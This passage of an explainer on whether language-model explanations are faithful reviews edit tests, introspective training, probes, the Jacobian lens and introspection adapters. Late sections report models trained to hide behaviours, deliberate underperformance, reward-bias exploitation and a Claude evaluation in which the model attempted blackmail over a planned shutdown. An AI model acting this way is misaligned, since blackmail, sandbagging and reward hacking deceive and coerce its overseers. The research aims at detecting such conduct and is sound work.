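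In the running example, an observer who knew only that the model had called the narrator unreliable might expect it to do so again after a small edit, and would be right in 38 of the 50 readings without the contradiction. An observer who had also read the model's explanation, "because he contradicts himself", would probably expect it to stop using the word, and would be right in only 12, so the explanation would have made the prediction worse.

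Measuring predictions has an advantage over the hint experiments because researchers don't need to trick the model. Newer models increasingly ignored the hints, which left too few cases to study. Mayne and colleagues report that Anthropic stopped using such a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But even a very capable model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes.

### Randomness and sensitivity to small changes

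Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests based on editing the input don't suit language models. They give three reasons:

- A model can give different answers and different explanations when it receives the same input twice.
- Changes that mean nothing to a person, such as removing a comma, can change its answer.
- An edited text may be unnatural enough to cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal, or the model may ignore the text and answer from what it already knows.

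Repeated sampling answers the first objection well, because the user compares rates instead of single outputs. Researchers can also calculate how much randomness limits a score. If a model calls the narrator unreliable in 38 of 50 readings, nobody can predict a single reading correctly more than 76 percent of the time, however faithful the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues calculated the highest possible gain for two models, given how often their answers varied. The limit was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for the largest Gemma 3 model, but their actual gains were about 35 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between the actual gains and 100 percent.

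Another option is to always take the most likely token. Rastogi did this, and none of the 1,264 answers changed when he repeated the question unchanged. But this setting hides changes too small to alter the top choice. If an edit lowers the probability of "unreliable" from 90 percent to 55, the model will still write it every time. Rastogi also measured the probabilities of the options, and when the comparison was between two places for the same sentence, they often pointed in the opposite direction from the model's choices.

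Taking more readings doesn't correct for a model's sensitivity to wording. If replacing the ice with the wind also changes the paragraph's rhythm, and the model responds to the rhythm, then 500 readings will measure the combined effect precisely without separating the change in rhythm from the change in content. The user needs many edits as well as many readings. Suppose ten irrelevant edits, such as changing the colour of the boots, each give between 35 and 43 "unreliable" readings out of 50. Removing the contradiction gives 38, which is no more effect than an irrelevant edit has, while removing the first-person voice gives 12, far below that range.

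In the 2025 study of tables, Mayne and colleagues checked for this by rewording the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. The model's answers were stable across wordings except near the point where they switched, and 91.4 percent of the edits that had failed under the original wording failed under all 50. Sensitivity to the prompt can't explain most of those failures. But the check covered one model on a simple task, and a story contains many more accidental cues than a person's age and level of education do.

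The last objection partly supports the test. A model that still calls the narrator unreliable after the contradiction is gone may be relying on habit or on other stories it has seen. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an answer stays the same without the feature cited to explain it, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Unnatural edits are a more serious problem, and the best protection is to ask someone who hasn't seen the original to read the edited story and say whether anything seems odd.

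They advise against treating a single run as definitive and recommend measuring sensitivity to the prompt separately. The ten irrelevant edits in the worked example would meet both conditions. They also want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions, but they still consider faithfulness necessary because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

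### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

If ordinary training gives models little reason to learn how they would respond to a changed text, developers could train them to predict their responses. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question with and without a particular cue, recorded both answers, and trained the model to say how its answer would change if the cue were removed.

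They used three kinds of cue with Qwen3-8B. The first was a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The second was the role a user claimed when making a request that the model might refuse. The third, which is close to the running example, was whether a system prompt presented a story in the first or the third person. The stories were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models that flatter users tend to judge the writer more kindly when the story is in the first person.

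This kind of training has an obvious weakness. The explanations describe the model as it was at the beginning, but training on them changes how the model behaves. By the end, it might have learned to describe a model that no longer exists. Guo and colleagues limited the change by adding a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

*training loss = error on the fixed explanations + λ × change in behaviour from the original model*

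λ sets how strongly training holds the model's behaviour in place. The behaviour still changed somewhat, so the explanations could be checked against both the original model and the current one. When the two behaved differently, the trained model described its current behaviour 79 percent of the time for the hints, 82 percent for the Reddit posts and 63 percent for the refusals, although it had never been trained on a correct explanation of that new behaviour. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the original model better.

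The researchers call this *introspective coupling*. To find out what it depends on, they generated new explanations at every step of training and deliberately made some of them wrong. The coupling appeared when at least 70 percent of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60 percent or less. But 70 percent is probably not a general threshold, because the coupling survived when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53 percent of the time. Accuracy did fall in that case, from 88 to 69 percent. The researchers also found evidence, in an experiment with different learning rates, that the coupling doesn't depend on agreement alone.

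The trained models could describe behaviour they had learned separately. In one test, Guo and colleagues taught a model to answer nonsense questions without giving it any examples of how to explain those answers. It correctly described how its answers would change in 90.5 percent of cases. A model that had the explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted this model's answers no better than chance.

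They also copied activations from one question to another and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. Across positions in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the explanation had come to depend on the same internal states as the answer, although the researchers don't claim that the model is aware of those states or has complete access to them.

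This is the most encouraging result of its kind, but the ability is narrow. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task with one kind of cue, and they don't know whether broader training would work as well. The question also named the cue. A model with this training might correctly answer that it would call the narrator unreliable even without the contradiction, but the user would still have to think of asking about the first-person voice.

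## Looking inside the model for what it registered and why it chose a word

Editing a story can show which details affect a model's reading, but not whether the model registered a detail that had no visible effect. For example, Claude's reading of "The Distaff Texts" left out Elizabeth's secret. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the secret there. They can also test whether the internal states that led to a word later affected the model's explanation of that word.

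### Finding a concept in the activations

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for contradictions, a researcher could run a model on 500 stories whose narrators contradict themselves and 500 whose narrators don't, record the activations at the end of each story, and fit a weight for every number:

*score = weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + …*

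If the probe scores contradictory narrators higher in new stories, the activations contain information that distinguishes them from the other narrators, but that information might not be about contradictions. If the contradictory narrators also drink more, for example, the probe may be detecting the drinking. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Eftekharizadeh reviews, showed that a probe's accuracy means little without comparing it to the accuracy of a similar probe on a control task.

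A probe can find only the concept that the researcher thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation pattern from a few of them:

*activation pattern ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …, with nearly all the strengths at zero*

Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name. The name is an interpretation, so a feature called "contradiction" might also respond to plot twists.

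An *attribution graph* links the features that are active on one prompt to each other and to the output, and estimates how much each contributed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. A graph for the word "unreliable" might link it to features for first-person narration and death but to none for contradiction. This would come closer than a probe's score to showing which features the model used to choose the word. But the estimates come from an approximate copy of the model, so researchers still need to test them by changing the features in the model itself.

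Finding a concept inside a model shows that the model encoded it, but not that the model used it. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments with an expert's wrong answer, two Llama models encoded the expert's choice almost equally clearly, with scores of 0.94 and 0.96 where 1 is perfect. Yet the expert's choice made the smaller model only about 30 percentage points more likely to give that answer, compared with 64 points for the larger one. The choice was also easiest to recover in the second or third layer, probably because the activations there are still close to the words of the prompt. Similarly, a search for the clearest trace of a contradiction could find where the model recorded the sentence about the ice, far from wherever it uses that sentence.

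### Changing the concept to see what depends on it

To find out whether a model used a concept, researchers change the concept and leave everything else alone. Rhyming verse is a good test because a writer who wants a line to rhyme has to plan its ending. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that a candidate rhyme was active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote the line. When they suppressed the candidate or replaced it with another word, the model wrote a different line, which suggests that the candidate had shaped the line and wasn't just an association with the previous one.

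*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) repeated this kind of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a first line about a soldier who marched into the night, the model had the pattern for "fight" active at the start of the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the strengths of the patterns for "fight" and "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

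A model may plan "unreliable" in the same way. If it selects the word several tokens early and builds the sentence towards it, the cause of the choice lies in the model's internal states at those earlier tokens, and a researcher who examines only the token just before the word could miss it.

The method also works for steps in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "spider" might already have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Those swaps worked only in later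 layers than the animal swaps did, which means the model had used "spider" before it arrived at the number.

### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues found these patterns with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would alter the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. Applying it to any activation pattern gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

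*token scores = softmax(U × normalise(J × activations))*

U is the part of the model that converts its final activations into scores for the next token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The activations make the model more likely to say the highest-ranked tokens at some point, though not necessarily next. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the copied text.

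Only about 25 of these word patterns are active at a time, and together they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on them. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, a country or some other item and name it. They split the full pattern for each item into a part the lens could read, which held 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and a remainder, which held the rest. When they swapped the readable part for another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

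The tool also shows that a concept can be present without affecting a particular output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. When they replaced it with "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The model must have used information about the language for those tasks too, but it didn't rely on the pattern the researchers had changed.

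The same may happen with a story. The lens could show "contradiction" while the model writes "unreliable". Changing "contradiction" inside the model could then alter its answer to a direct question about contradictions without making "unreliable" less likely.

### What a model holds without stating it

Models leave some things unsaid that they could easily put into words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its response with the option it preferred less. Just after the prefilled choice, the lens showed a prominent "BUT". In 88 percent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option anyway. So if a user switches models after a reading, the new model could confidently defend "unreliable" without voicing an objection that it represents internally.

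A model can also use information that isn't yet available for it to report. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers with the lens while Claude did this, and swapping the pattern for one number with the pattern for another didn't move the line breaks. When they asked Claude how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and a similar swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

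This makes it harder to say what the model noticed. A contradiction in the story might make "unreliable" more likely by a route that the lens doesn't detect. The model might then represent the contradiction in a reportable form only when the user asks why it chose the word. Its explanation would name the right cause, even though a search for reportable concepts at the moment of the choice would have found nothing.

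The order of the text and the question also matters. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same passage after one of two questions. When asked which word came next, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the lens showed the word "adjective" only when the question was what part of speech came next. So asking "Is this narrator reliable?" before pasting in a story may change what the model registers in a reportable form while processing it.

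The lens has limits that matter for fiction. It finds only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. It also lists words without showing how they relate. "House", "ice" and "lie" might all be on the list for the drowned brother's story, but that wouldn't show that the model had connected the ice with the claim about staying indoors. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and many exchanges fail. In one test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 exchanges made the expected answer the most likely one, or 101 at double strength. An absent word is therefore weak evidence that the model missed something. Anyone can try the method on open models, and *J-Space*, a walk-through on the Hugging Face website, shows a small example on one.

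### Tools that answer in sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complex outputs that someone has to interpret. A newer kind of tool describes a model's internal state in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to turn an activation pattern into a description and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilt pattern accurate, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions in advance.

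They gave the tool to automated agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This suggests that the descriptions contain useful information, but an investigator can benefit from a description that is only partly true.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that tools of this kind can produce statements that have no basis in the activations. Scoring descriptions by how well they allow the pattern to be rebuilt reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose the description is "a grieving man whose account of the winter doesn't add up". If "grieving man" and "winter" are enough to rebuild the pattern, the claim that his account doesn't add up won't lower the score even if it is false. The describing model was presumably also trained on a lot of literary criticism,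 so it might add that claim because it is common there, as the original model may have done with "unreliable". A researcher could delete the claim and see whether the rebuilt pattern gets worse, or run the tool on a version of the story without the contradiction and see whether the claim disappears. Even a correct description would show only that the model had encoded the contradiction.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe themselves. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the *adapter*, to make any version it was added to state its own habit.

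They tested the adapter on 56 models from a benchmark called AuditBench. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and its makers had trained it not to confess. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 59% |
| Next-best tool | 53% |
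| Best tool that examines the model's internals | 44% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, and the adapter often produces reports of habits that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training examples. Shenoy and colleagues also applied a version of the adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed. Those models reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of responses, compared with 15.8 percent for comparable models without the habit. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

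The adapter also failed to reveal why one model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of a reward system. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported that they were aimed at a higher reward. A similar adapter might get a model to report that it often writes about goblins, or that it calls most first-person narrators unreliable. The adapter wouldn't show why the model used "unreliable" for the drowned brother's story in particular.

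### What would falsify a claim that the explanation used the cause

Suppose a researcher reports that a model's explanation of "unreliable" drew on the state that produced the word. Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for judging such claims. The researcher replaces the model's representation of the cause with that of a different cause, and the explanation has to move towards the one that the different cause would have produced. It also has to move further than it does after a matched edit that carries no information about the cause:

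*specific effect = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit*

The right control depends on the evidence, because each kind has its own innocent explanation:

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components of the model account for most of the effect | They matter for any fluent text | Other components of the same kind, in the same layers and of similar general importance |
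| States copied from the original answer change the explanation | Any foreign states would change it | States from a run with a different cause |
| An edit along a pattern that predicts the cause changes the explanation | The procedure for finding patterns yields effective ones whatever the labels are | A pattern found with scrambled labels |

For the last kind of evidence, the claim fails if the control reproduces half or more of the effect at the upper end of its 95 percent interval. The researcher also has to settle on the method before seeing the final results, and check that the real and control edits changed the activations by similar amounts.

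The scrambled labels were the most useful control. They reproduced most of one pattern's effect, although that pattern had clearly outperformed random patterns that resembled the model's usual activations. A researcher who had used only the random patterns as a control would have reported a success. The pattern's effect was also only 0.28 percent of what changing the expert's choice in the prompt would have produced.

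The other precautions mattered too. An early version of the copying test seemed to work, but only because deleting the expert's sentence had shifted the later tokens. In the smallest model, a promising effect on one set of questions disappeared on the final set. In the one test this model passed, the real edit was about three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other.

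A claim that fails is only "not established", and one that passes still needs a fair comparison and a well-chosen alternative cause. The 50 percent limit is a convention, and a stricter researcher could reasonably choose 20 percent, but the exact value matters less than setting it in advance.

### Applying the standard to "unreliable"

The standard requires a known cause. In the worked example with 50 readings, removing the contradiction lowered the rate of "unreliable" only from 80 to 76 percent, so there is almost no effect to explain. A researcher would first need a story and a model for which the contradiction matters, such as a pair where removing it lowers the rate from 80 to 20 percent.

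The researcher next writes a second version of the story with a different contradiction. The narrator now hears the wind instead of the ice, but gives two dates for the funeral. The researcher adjusts this version until it has the same number of tokens as the first and the model produces "unreliable" equally often. Both contradictions support the word, which avoids a weakness in Eftekharizadeh's design, where changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain.

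The researcher then collects readings of the first version in which the model itself wrote that the narrator is "unreliable". Eftekharizadeh held the answer fixed, so some models had to explain an answer they would not have given rather than a choice they had made. Before asking for the explanation, the researcher replaces the states at "is", where the model computed the probabilities for the next word, with states from a reading of the funeral version. The researcher leaves the story's states unchanged, because replacing them would also change the information the model retrieves from the text.

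If the explanation draws on the replaced states, it should now be more likely to mention the funeral dates, even though the visible story contains no conflicting dates. In an invented example, the replacement raises that probability from 2 to 12 percent. As a control, the researcher copies in states from a third version, in which the narrator contradicts himself about his age. If those states raise the probability of mentioning the funeral dates to 9 percent, the control reproduces 7 of the 10 points and the claim fails. If they raise it to only 4 percent, the control reproduces 2 points, and the claim passes as long as the margin of error around that share stays below half.

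Passing this test would show that the explanation used information about which contradiction the model had found, but not that this information had produced the word. To test that, the researcher would have to remove the same information before the model chose the word and see whether "unreliable" became less likely. If an explanation passed both tests, there would be strong reason to think it was faithful. An explanation that failed the first test might have drawn on the model's states at other tokens, particularly if the model had planned the word before it reached "is".

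### From short prompts to literary subtext

None of these experiments tested how a model interprets literary subtext. Eftekharizadeh used multiple-choice questions, and Shenoy and colleagues looked for trained habits. Gurnee and colleagues had models write stories rather than interpret them. They found that when they suppressed the reportable patterns, the stories contained less language about experience but were only slightly worse.

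Two of their other cases come closer. In one, a user says they took a painkiller and the pain is gone. When the user gave a dangerous dose of 8,000 milligrams, the lens gave "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message. When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, the lens gave "safe". The user had said nothing about danger, so the model must have inferred it from the number, much as a reader of "The Distaff Texts" has to infer danger from a sweet residue.

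In the other, Sonnet 4.5 processed a set of invented emails that revealed an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed a group of patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Its representation of the situation as fictional had therefore affected its behavior.

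The same approach could show more about the readings of "The Distaff Texts". A researcher with access to Claude's activations could rerun the saved conversation, which would recompute essentially the same states, and look for "poison" where the narrator mentions the residue and where Jessica serves the wine. Replacing "poison" with "medicine" in those activations would then test whether Claude's reading depended on it. Elizabeth's secret would be harder to find. "Sister" or "disguise" might appear near Julian's name, but the secret is that two characters are the same person, and a list of separate words can't express that.
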